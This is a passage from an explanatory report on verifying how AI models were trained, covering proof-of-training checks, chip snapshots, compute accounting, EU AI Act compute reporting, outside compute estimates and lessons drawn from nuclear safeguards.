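Pr(verifier rejects a transcript with a false dataset) ≥ 1 − *δ*₂,

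where *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ are both much smaller than one half. The second line has to hold against every computationally feasible way of producing a false transcript, however much it costs. In practice, no affordable check will notice a few changed examples among billions, so the team concentrated on datasets that are wrong in substantial part.

A protocol needs two properties to meet this standard. Uniqueness means that the developer cannot find a second dataset that would produce the same final weights through honest training. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that could not have come from training on the declared data.

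Different reactor histories can leave the same isotope ratios in fuel, and inspectors cannot change the physics responsible. But a regulator could set rules for AI training in advance and reject any transcript that breaks them, which would leave far fewer training histories to tell apart.

For faithfulness, the most reliable tool is again to repeat a segment. Choi and colleagues measure the error as

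error = ‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ‖ / [½ · (‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖)],

where *W*ᵢ₋₁ and *W*ᵢ are the declared checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, *Ŵ*ᵢ is the verifier's own result, and the double bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. The denominator is the average distance that the weights moved. If they moved 10 units in both the original and the repetition, and the two results are 0.5 units apart, the error is 0.05. The segment passes if the error is below a tolerance *ε* with high probability. A tight tolerance causes false alarms, and a loose one lets false records through.

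Repeating every segment of training is impractical for a verifier. A government that did so would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits combined. Choi and colleagues therefore looked for tests that need less computation, could cover every segment, and could show which ones to repeat.

### What a checkpoint shows about recent data

Their main cheap test uses the fact that a model predicts text better if it has just trained on it. They define memorisation as

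*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*,

where *d* is a piece of training text, *W* a checkpoint, and the held-out text comes from the same source but took no part in training. Suppose the average loss on held-out text stays at 3.00. Before the model trains on *d*, its loss on *d* is also about 3.00, so memorisation is zero. Just afterwards, the loss on *d* might be 2.90, which gives a memorisation of 0.10, and later it might drift back to 2.95 as the model trains on other things.

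The team trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. Average memorisation of each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint right after that segment, then gradually declined. The same pattern appeared in published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Sampling 1 percent of the data was usually enough to detect it, and 0.1 percent was sometimes enough. The pattern was clearer in larger models. Towards the end of training, when developers reduce the learning rate, the pattern became faint in the smallest Pythia model but remained clear in the largest.

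This test has two advantages over the membership tests that failed on single Pythia checkpoints. It averages over many texts, and it compares the checkpoints from just before and just after the model trained on those texts. The comparison requires a record of the data order.

The test also exposed two kinds of false transcript in the team's experiments. One kind joined two separate GPT-2 runs, and the other included checkpoints that the team had interpolated rather than produced by training. In both, the expected pattern of memorisation was missing or broke off.

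### Omitted and added data

A developer might declare more training than it carried out. To test for this, the verifier looks at how much the memorisation of each text changed over a segment and sets a threshold that only a small share of held-out texts fall below, say 10 percent. Texts that the model trained on rarely fall below it. If the developer skipped a share *κ* of the declared texts, those texts should behave like held-out ones, so

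share of declared texts below the threshold ≥ *κ* · share of held-out texts below the threshold.

Dividing the share of declared texts below the threshold by the share of held-out texts below it therefore gives an upper limit for *κ*. If those shares are 2 percent and 10 percent, the developer skipped at most 20 percent of the segment.

Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 segments with 0, 5, 50 or 95 percent of the data left out. Using 1 percent of the data, the test consistently distinguished complete segments from incomplete ones, even when only 5 percent was missing. It also worked on the two larger Pythia models, but for the smallest one the upper limit was too loose to be useful. A high limit doesn't prove that data is missing, so the verifier would treat it as a reason to repeat the segment.

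Regulators who set compute thresholds worry instead that a developer will declare less training than it carried out. The memorisation test fails in this case, because the verifier cannot measure memorisation of texts that the developer has not disclosed. In one experiment, the team added undeclared data to one GPT-2 training segment, either an extra 50 percent of text from the same source or an extra 5 percent of computer code. The memorisation test did not show a difference, but the weights moved further than in neighbouring segments. When the team repeated the segment with only the declared data, the result clearly differed from the declared checkpoint.

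The test that needs little compute can confirm that the developer used the data on its list. Evidence that the list is complete comes from the distances between checkpoints and, above all, from repeating segments of training. The protocol therefore also repeats some randomly chosen segments, which Choi and colleagues expect will catch additions spread over much of a run. They acknowledge that their methods do not yet cover small additions.

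### Committing to a random seed

Uniqueness requires a different tool, which has to be in place before training starts. Computers generate "random" starting weights and data orders from a number called a seed. Choi and colleagues would have the developer calculate the seed from the dataset itself:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*).

*H* is a cryptographic hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the pieces of training data, ∘ joins strings together, and *r* is a short random number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. Public algorithms then turn the seed *s* into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in the dataset produces a different seed and therefore an unrelated order.

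A verifier with the dataset can recalculate the seed and compare the starting weights directly. To check the order, the verifier counts how many texts from a declared segment show an above-median rise in memorisation at the next checkpoint. If the order were false, each text would have an even chance of being above the median. The chance of 70 or more out of 100 being above it would be about 1 in 25,000, so that result would be strong evidence that the declared order is right. The checkpoints would also not match the order declared for a false dataset.

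Choi and colleagues argue informally that no efficient method could find a second dataset and starting point that lead to the same model, and they leave parts of the argument for future work. Their rule also requires the developer to have the data before training on it, so they say the protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the model's own answers become the data. That was a modest limitation in 2023, but reinforcement learning is now one of the two stages of training at Anthropic.

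### Cost and scale

The new tests can use as little as 1.3 percent of the original run's compute. For every segment, the verifier calculates losses on 1 percent of the declared data at two checkpoints. It also calculates losses at one checkpoint on two more samples of the same size, one from held-out data and one from the rest of the run. Together, these calculations cover the equivalent of 4 percent of the data. Calculating a loss takes about a third as many operations as a training step, which brings the total to 1.3 percent of the compute. For Llama 3 70B, this would be about 85,000 of the 6.4 million chip-hours that Meta reported.

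With 18 checkpoints, as in the GPT-2 experiment, repeating one segment adds about 5.6 percent to the compute used for training. More frequent checkpoints make the segments shorter, so repeating one takes less compute, but storing the checkpoints takes more space.

Choi and colleagues ran their experiments on four graphics chips. By the six-times formula, the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is about 1.5 million times higher. Memorisation became clearer as models grew from 70 million to 1 billion weights, which is encouraging, but applying this result to models near the threshold is a long extrapolation.

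The team offers heuristics without a proof of security. They showed that their tests responded to the false transcripts they tried and to those known from work on proof of learning, and they invited other researchers to look for weaknesses. The protocol also requires the developer to show the verifier its data, code and weights, which companies guard closely. The verifier needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run.

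### Weight snapshots from the chips

Anyone who checks a transcript after training relies on checkpoints that the developer chose to present. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that the chips record evidence during training. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would briefly pause training and copy the weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep the copy. The firmware would calculate the copy's hash and either store the hash in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to or send it to a server that the verifier trusts.

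An inspector who later reads the hash can ask the developer for the matching copy and for a training transcript that leads to it. If the developer substituted a different copy, the hash would not match. A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot contains only a slice of it. Shavit notes that a slice is useless to the verifier on its own. Its use is as a fixed reference for testing a transcript.

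These hashes would date from the training itself, unlike the hash of the Norwegian reactor's data file, which researchers calculated years after the events. The finished weights also help to check a transcript, because a transcript that does not end in them is false. But they only constrain the end of the run, and a false transcript would also have to match every snapshot taken during training and the data order that the developer had committed to. Most of the assurance in these schemes therefore comes from records that developers or chips fix during training.

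Inspectors would not have to visit every chip, because one snapshot from a prohibited run is enough to reveal it. For a single inspected chip, the chance of finding such a snapshot is roughly

(share of chips used for the run) · (1 − e^(−*f**T*)),

where *f* is the average number of snapshots per chip per day and *T* the number of days between inspections. With one snapshot every ten days and inspections every 30 days, the second factor is 0.95. Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would have to sample from an owner with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a run:

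| Training run | Training compute | Chips inspected per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 24,300 |
| PaLM, a Google model | 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,980 |
| Hypothetical model with 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 |
| Hypothetical model with 1 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 |

The largest runs are the easiest to detect because they use the most chips. These are calculations, not field results, and Shavit presents the system as a high-level design with unsolved problems. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. The firmware cannot easily distinguish training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The design also depends on a reliable way to verify transcripts, and Choi and colleagues made a first attempt at one.

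### Accounting for every chip-hour

A developer can provide an accurate transcript of one run without disclosing another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, a way to limit this problem that draws on then-unpublished work by Baker and colleagues. A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do. The verifier repeats parts of the declared work to confirm that it happened as stated, then checks whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a violation.

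Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier has confirmed work that accounts for 7 million, only 200,000 are left. That is about 3 percent of the chip-hours Meta reported for Llama 3 70B, so a second run of that size could not have happened there in that time. The fixed total of chip-hours makes false records harder to sustain, because a developer who understates one run has to explain what the chips were doing instead, and the verifier can test that explanation too. Cloud and energy data could provide a further outside check.

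The argument works only if the verifier knows how many chips there are. Scher and Thiergart rate several ways of finding out as highly feasible. They estimate that inspectors could count chips by their serial identifiers in less than a year, and that chips could report their approximate location using timed signals in two to four years. They are less confident about the next step, repeating another country's workloads. This requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which they call "a tall order". They say the vast majority of the mechanisms they review need years of research and development, but they think it is feasible to verify many agreements given strong political will.

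### Recording network traffic

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system designed to work without chips that both sides trust. Simple devices called network taps would copy the data entering and leaving a group of AI servers and calculate hashes of it. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the developer would keep the data. Later, the verifier would pick hashes at random, and the developer would have to supply the matching data to a sealed room inside its own facility. At least three separate computers there, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, would repeat the computation and compare their answers before releasing a result.

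If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

provided that every check of a false record detects it. With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95 percent chance of noticing if 1 percent of the records are false. It takes about 3,000 checks to do the same for 0.1 percent. These numbers do not grow with the size of the data centre, which is why Cankaya expects sampling to be affordable.

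These tests work only if repeated computations match closely. Cankaya argues that they can match exactly if the developer records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided between chips, and how many requests were processed together. The verifier can then add up the numbers in the original order and reproduce the same rounding errors. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights, but only for inference (running a finished model) and with software not yet optimised for speed.

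Other parts of the system also exist separately. Stock exchanges and telecommunications companies use network taps, and university researchers have built a device that removes hidden signals from network traffic. But the complete system is still a design. Cankaya's step-by-step example follows a request to a finished model. Monitoring a training run would be harder because the servers exchange far more data with one another. Taps would have to handle that traffic or surround the entire cluster, and engineers are still studying whether taps can do either at the necessary speeds.

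### Zero-knowledge proofs

All the methods so far require a person or a trusted machine to see the developer's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic technique that can show a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a particular training procedure, applied to a secret dataset, produced a secret set of weights, and the verifier would not need to repeat any of the training.

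The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than the use of a finished model because it is longer, often random, and made up of many steps that each depend on the one before. Early practical protocols handled little more than logistic regression, a simple statistical model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an image network. At that rate, proving the 143,000 steps of a Pythia run would take about four years, even if each step were no larger than one for VGG-11.

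Liang and colleagues consider it impractical with current techniques to prove every step for a large language model, so their method proves a checkpoint's loss instead. The developer commits to a checkpoint by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it. An auditor chooses the test texts only after that, so the developer cannot adapt the model to them. The developer then proves what loss the checkpoint achieves on those texts, without revealing the weights. In the team's benchmarks, generating proofs for the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verifying them took less than half a second.

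The amount of computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long the developer trained the model, because the proof covers only the finished checkpoint. For the same reason, it cannot confirm a declaration of training compute, which cannot be determined from the loss alone. ZkAudit, another system in the survey, comes closer to what a regulator would need. The developer commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then ask further questions about either. This again requires proving the training itself, which still takes too much computation for large language models.

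## Estimating and cross-checking declared training compute from outside

Nobody can yet prove cryptographically how a developer trained a large language model, and transcript checks are still experiments and designs. But the EU already requires developers to state how much compute they used. An official who doubts a declared figure has to rely on coarser evidence, such as a second calculation, an electricity reading or a cloud company's records.

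### What developers have to report

Under the EU AI Act, a company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market is a provider. According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Article 53 and Annex XI require nearly all providers to keep technical documentation. This must include the computational resources used for training (for example in FLOP), the training time, the model's design and its known or estimated energy consumption. Providers must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request.

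Providers of larger models have further duties. If a provider trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model is at least as capable as the most advanced models and could therefore pose a systemic risk. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission, with supporting evidence, within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

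The two-week rule means that a notification may contain a forecast, whereas a declaration of burnup always describes the past. Companies plan expensive runs in detail, and the JRC study concludes that they can predict total compute with high confidence once they have committed the chips, a few days to two weeks before training starts. It recommends a more detailed submission when training is complete.

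These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. In the United States, California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Both set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's.

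The number of declarations is likely to grow. Kumar and Manning forecast in April 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. With that many models, regulators need checks that take little work per model.

### Two ways to count

The parameter-based count is the six-times formula, applied to each stage of training. The hardware-based count starts from the chips:

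*C* = *n* · *P* · *t* · *u*,

where *n* is the number of chips, *P* the theoretical peak speed of one chip, *t* the duration of training and *u* the utilisation, meaning the share of the peak that the chips achieve in practice.

Meta used 16,384 H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second for numbers stored in 16 bits. If such a cluster ran for 70 days, or about 6.05 million seconds, at an assumed 40 percent of its peak, the result would be

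*C* = 16,384 · 10¹⁵ · (6.05 × 10⁶) · 0.40 ≈ 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is close to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ from the six-times formula. At 20 percent utilisation it would be 2.0 × 10²⁵, and at 60 percent 5.9 × 10²⁵. The number format matters too. Chips typically work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so someone who assumes the wrong format will be off by a factor of two.

The hardware-based count covers everything the developer's chips do during training, including generating answers during reinforcement learning, which a count of weight updates would miss. But it cannot show how much compute went to each technique, and it leaves out work done on another company's chips, such as when a developer pays to use someone else's model. Records can also become unwieldy, because some piece of hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips. The JRC study therefore suggests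 that regulators accept averages instead of a log for every chip.

A company can calculate the parameter-based count before training begins and break it down by technique. But a regulator needs the dataset size and architecture details to check it, which developers often treat as trade secrets. The study recommends hardware-based measurement as the main method because it is simpler and reveals less information, but also proposes requiring providers to report both figures.

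### How far honest counts differ

The research group Epoch AI compared the two counts for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information. On average, the counts differed by a factor of 1.4 (±0.68). Earlier work, in which researchers had to guess some of the inputs, found differences of up to a factor of 2.

The JRC study proposes that regulators treat a gap of more than a factor of 10 between the two estimates as implausible and therefore as evidence of non-compliance. If the gap is smaller but still looks odd, they could ask the provider to justify each estimate and disclose the numbers behind it. This standard is much looser than the one for spent fuel, where predictions for the Fork detector came within about 6 percent of the measurements on average. It will expose gross errors and misunderstandings about what to count, but it won't settle cases near the threshold. For example,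 a provider could honestly arrive at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by one method and 1.6 × 10²⁵ by the other, so the same model would be below the threshold by the first estimate and above it by the second.

For such cases, the study suggests taking the geometric mean of the two figures, which is the square root of their product. Here that gives 1.13 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. If the true ratio of the higher estimate to the lower is 1.4, the mean is about 18 percent above the lower estimate. The study rounds this up to 20 percent and proposes that providers need not itemise techniques that together use less than that share of the total. Preference tuning, a late stage of training in which a model learns to favour better-rated answers, is one such technique. For Tülu 405B, a version of Meta's 405-billion-weight model, it took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to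 train the original model.

The study considers the comparison highly feasible, since Article 53 already requires much of the information and Article 91 allows the Commission to request more. But it identifies the inability to detect fraudulent reporting as the main weakness. Both counts rest on figures from the provider, so agreement between them shows only that the declaration is consistent. The Norwegian reactor's records were stronger evidence because two kinds of sensor had measured different physical quantities. To measure training directly, the authority or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

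### Energy use and cloud records

Electricity use provides a third estimate. The regulator works out how many hours the chips ran from the energy consumed, then converts the hours into operations. Suppose a training run used 7 gigawatt-hours, and each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, drew one kilowatt. That makes 7 million chip-hours. For H100 chips at 40 percent of their peak, the compute would be

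(7 × 10⁶) · 3,600 · 10¹⁵ · 0.40 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The energy figure could come from the provider's documentation under Annex XI or from wider corporate reporting on environmental impact. It has to be detailed enough to isolate one training run, so a company's annual electricity total would not be enough. The energy-based estimate also needs the same utilisation figure as the hardware-based count, so the two are not fully independent.

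Cloud companies could supply evidence that the developer did not produce. Many developers rent their chips from firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which keep records for billing and monitoring performance. These records can help identify a training run, because few other customers use tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for long periods. They also put an upper limit on the run's compute, since a customer cannot have used more than it rented. Data on traffic between the chips could make the estimate more precise, but it would still be an upper limit.

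Cloud company records are a better check than a second calculation by the provider, but they are less useful when the provider and the cloud company are closely linked or are the same firm. Jurisdiction is also a problem, because about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe. The JRC study suggests a voluntary version, in which providers ask their cloud companies for records and submit them as proof, but warns that a provider with a strong enough incentive might still evade oversight.

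The regulator can make these comparisons only if it knows that a training run took place. To find undeclared runs, the study discusses requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks must do to prevent money laundering, and keeping a map of large computing clusters. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. About 100,000 H100 chips have that peak, and at 40 percent utilisation they could reach the EU threshold in three days.

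Audits inside the company could be much more exact. Dean and Larsen estimate that their proposed disclosures of computing use could be accurate to within about 6 percent, even if companies had strong reasons to mislead. They argue that this would take extra auditing, because the basic version of their scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development. Companies have yet to adopt the system, whereas the factor of 2 comes from comparisons of real models. Anthropic has published figures on how it allocates its compute and says that the outside evaluators it plans to bring in will monitor them.

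### Estimates for models whose developers disclose little

Many developers publish neither the number of chips nor the amount of text used in training. In those cases, Epoch AI and other outside researchers apply the same formulas to evidence such as company statements, press reports and the prices that customers pay. They can also compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know.

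OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which have a peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 16-bit numbers. The JRC study gives two to four months as the usual length of a large run and 20 to 60 percent as the usual utilisation. The low ends of both ranges give about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the high ends about 4.9 × 10²⁵. Even an outsider who knew the exact number of chips could therefore only estimate the training compute to within a sixfold range, which includes the EU threshold.

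Good data on utilisation would narrow the range, but Epoch AI had estimates of it for only 22 models when it analysed the growth of training compute. According to the documentation for its model database, the 90 percent interval extends a factor of 3 in either direction for estimates labelled "confident", 10 for "likely" and about 30 for "speculative". A speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has an interval from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶. Estimates this uncertain can help in studying long-term trends but are almost useless for checking a single declaration.

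A company's total spending is a very poor guide to the size of any particular training run. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 at almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. The JRC study puts the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP at roughly $7 million. At that price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $70 million, less than 1 percent of the quarter's total.

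In December 2026 outside researchers had a rare chance to compare their estimates with a developer's statement. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the training compute for Claude models had typically been too high. Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

One estimator revised a guess within a day or so. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post by backslashN, had estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series. Nesov now thought that a combination of different assumptions was more likely:

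| Quantity | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use for each token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per weight in use | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Training compute by the six-times formula | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Equivalent number of H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The compute estimate fell by a factor of four but the number of chips only by half, because chips run more slowly with 16-bit numbers. Nesov also had to lower the assumed efficiency with which chips run the finished model, so that the smaller model would still fit what was known about Anthropic's profit margins. Before Anthropic's statement, both sets of assumptions had seemed compatible with the public evidence, and nothing in it favored the lower figure. This is another case of non-uniqueness, but here it comes from a shortage of information, so better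 disclosure could remove it.

Kaplan's statement doesn't show how large the errors were, because it gives only a general limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the particular model being estimated may have used far less. Kaplan is also an interested party, and outsiders are as poorly equipped to check the statement as they were to make good estimates. Even so, a statement from someone with access to the records deserves more weight than a chain of guesses.

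The JRC study recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If Kaplan is right, some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 would have fallen below that threshold, and they may also fall below the thresholds in California and New York.

### Why capability is a weak guide to compute

A regulator could also compare a model's performance with its declared compute. The JRC study suggests this could be useful for spot checks on models declared to be well below the threshold. The comparison needs no confidential information, but it works only if the relationship between compute and capability is stable, and that relationship changes quickly.

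To measure that movement, researchers first need to compare models from different years, which have often taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine many benchmarks into a single scale. They model a score as

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*K* − *D*))),

where *K* is the capability of the model, *D* the difficulty of the benchmark and *s* how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50 percent. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests together.

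The scale is built without assuming how capability depends on compute or changes over time, so researchers can use it to compare how much compute it took to reach the same level in different years. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. The compute needed to train a model at that level could therefore fall from well above the EU threshold to well below it within two years.

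A regulator who used last year's models as a reference would thus overestimate a new model's compute by a factor of six. Correcting for the average trend helps, but the correction is uncertain. If a developer's true rate were fourfold or ninefold a year instead of sixfold, the corrections over two years would be 16 and 81, an about fivefold difference. Developers also keep many improvements secret, so outsiders do not know how far ahead of the average a company is. Kaplan considers algorithmic progress the dominant cause of recent gains in capability, which would help explain why estimates based on capability come out too high.

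The later stages of training weaken the inference further. According to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, and more pretraining usually meant a more capable model. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, distillation and synthetic data.

Anthropic's figures illustrate how capability can rise with little change in pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons are rough because the two companies measure loss on different text and the index scores come from tests with different settings. The difference in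 text does not affect the comparison among the three Sonnet models. Their later training also used compute, so the figures do not show that the models improved without additional compute, only that someone who inferred pretraining from capability would have seen growth when there was hardly any.

### Shared measurements from data centres

Much of the uncertainty in these estimates comes from a lack of reference data. At Clab, researchers could calibrate their detectors on assemblies with trusted histories. A 2026 proposal would create similar reference data for AI by having publicly funded computing centres publish measurements from their chips, with a record of what the chips were doing.

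The measurements are telemetry, the readings a chip already produces about its own operation. On Nvidia's chips, these include temperature, clock speed, power draw, memory use and data transfers. Collecting them once a second does not slow the work down, and they contain no weights or training data. Rahman and Tajdari showed in 2026 that a classifier could use them to recognise training with 98.2 percent accuracy across different hardware, provided the operator was acting in good faith.

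Even that high accuracy could produce many false alarms in a busy data centre. Suppose a centre runs 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are training runs, and the classifier is wrong 1.8 percent of the time for both kinds of job. The classifier would correctly flag about 10 training runs and wrongly flag about 18 other jobs. Recognising a training run also doesn't by itself show how much compute it used in FLOP.

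The proposal is to start in Switzerland, where the Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Researchers used it to train Apertus, a language model whose weights and training data are public, so there would be few secrets to protect. Other public centres could join later. The shared archive would give researchers labelled examples of training, inference and work unrelated to AI, which they could use to develop common standards and compare methods. They could add other measurements over time, such as network traffic or electromagnetic radiation from the chips.

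The operator controls the software that produces the readings, so a verifier currently cannot confirm that they are genuine. Researchers have proposed secure channels and tamper-resistant monitoring software to fix this. External sensors would depend less on the operator, but electromagnetic signals can reveal details of a model's design, which developers would want to protect.

Participation would also be voluntary, and the centres most willing to join are those that regulators worry about least. A company might cite its participation as a reason to refuse stricter checks. These problems matter less for calibration than for enforcement, because researchers need an open centre with accurate records to learn what the readings mean. They would still have to show that measurements from Alps apply to commercial clusters, which may use different chips and run much larger models.

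## What AI verification proposals take from nuclear safeguards

Most writers who apply nuclear safeguards to AI borrow the IAEA's accounting and facility inspections, not its isotope measurements. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some cover the early years of the atomic bomb, Cold War strategy or the safety of nuclear power stations. Those about international agreements often use the IAEA as a model, and verification is their most persistent concern.

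### Chips in place of uranium

The usual proposal is to track advanced computer chips roughly as the IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium. Chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. According to Hatz, even supporters acknowledge two limits. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect. A developer can also release a model's weights to people who never had the chips to train it, a risk with no direct nuclear parallel.

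*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) borrows the arms-control term "national technical means", meaning a state's own tools for watching others, such as satellites. It sorts ten ways of detecting unauthorised training runs or data centres by whether they need the suspected country's co-operation or special rules for hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls IAEA verification "a vital role model" because it combines inspections, cameras, environmental sampling, satellite images and accounting. It cites the discovery of discrepancies in North Korea's declaration as a success for this combination, although isotope measurements exposed them.

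Baker and colleagues divide verification much as the IAEA does, into checking that declarations are correct and checking that they are complete. To check declared computing, a verifier has to confirm that models and their outputs were produced as claimed and have the required properties. To rule out undeclared computing, the verifier has to account for all the work done in known data centres and confirm that no hidden ones exist. They also borrow some of the IAEA's working practices. Inspectors would read the logs of monitoring devices on site, under the owner's supervision, and the owner could examine a random sample of the devices to make sure they did nothing but monitor.

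### Baker's review of the nuclear record

Baker's 2023 study, carried out mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, contains the fullest review of how nuclear verification has performed. It covers three families of treaties and looks for serious violations that the verifiers missed. In each family, the strongest system in wide use has no known major failure:

| Treaties | Main methods | Record of the strongest system |
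|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | Declarations, IAEA inspections, investigation of suspect sites | Detected undeclared activities in Iran, the one known case of a serious attempt |
| US–Soviet and US–Russian arms limits | Exchanged data, satellites, mutual inspections | One allegation of a serious secret violation, 26 years after the treaty on intermediate-range missiles took effect |
| Nuclear test bans | A worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations | Detected all six of North Korea's known tests |

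This is a good record, but it includes few real tests. Baker points out that only Iran is known to have pursued a weapons programme while the IAEA's additional protocol applied. Delays are also common. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether there was undeclared material in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol. A programme could also have stayed secret from the public, although governments that succeed in building a weapon usually want others to know.

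The evidence is stronger for declared facilities. In about 50 years, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under a comprehensive agreement. States that wanted weapons, such as Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, built secret facilities instead.

Inspectors at declared sites mostly look, count, measure objects with tapes, and tip cans to feel their weight. They use radiation detectors and laboratory samples for subtler problems. Even a false declaration can help them, because it commits the state to details they can check. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. Syria had also stopped the deliveries after a building was destroyed that the agency later judged very likely to have been a secret reactor.

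### The conditions for Baker's optimism

To apply this history to AI, Baker narrows the question to rules on training that requires very large numbers of specialised chips. The chips would have built-in features to help a verifier, such as a log that shows any tampering. Shavit's proposed weight snapshots are one version of this idea. Baker then asks whether states accepted difficulties in the nuclear case comparable to the main ones such a system would face.

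Secrecy is one difficulty. States might have to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Companies might object to inspectors near sensitive equipment, but under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the objects on top of each other's missiles through soft covers that hid the objects' design.

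Baker roughly calculates that the direct cost of inspecting chips would be no higher than states accept for nuclear inspections. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022. The special features would also make chips more expensive to produce and use up some of their computing power, but Baker gives no comparable estimate for these effects.

The last is the lack of legal authority and precedent. IAEA safeguards started with research reactors, spread to all declared facilities, and began to cover undeclared ones in earnest only after the discovery of Iraq's programme. The negotiators of the older agreements had assumed intelligence agencies would find secret facilities. When this proved wrong, each state had to ratify the stronger rules separately, and many still have not.

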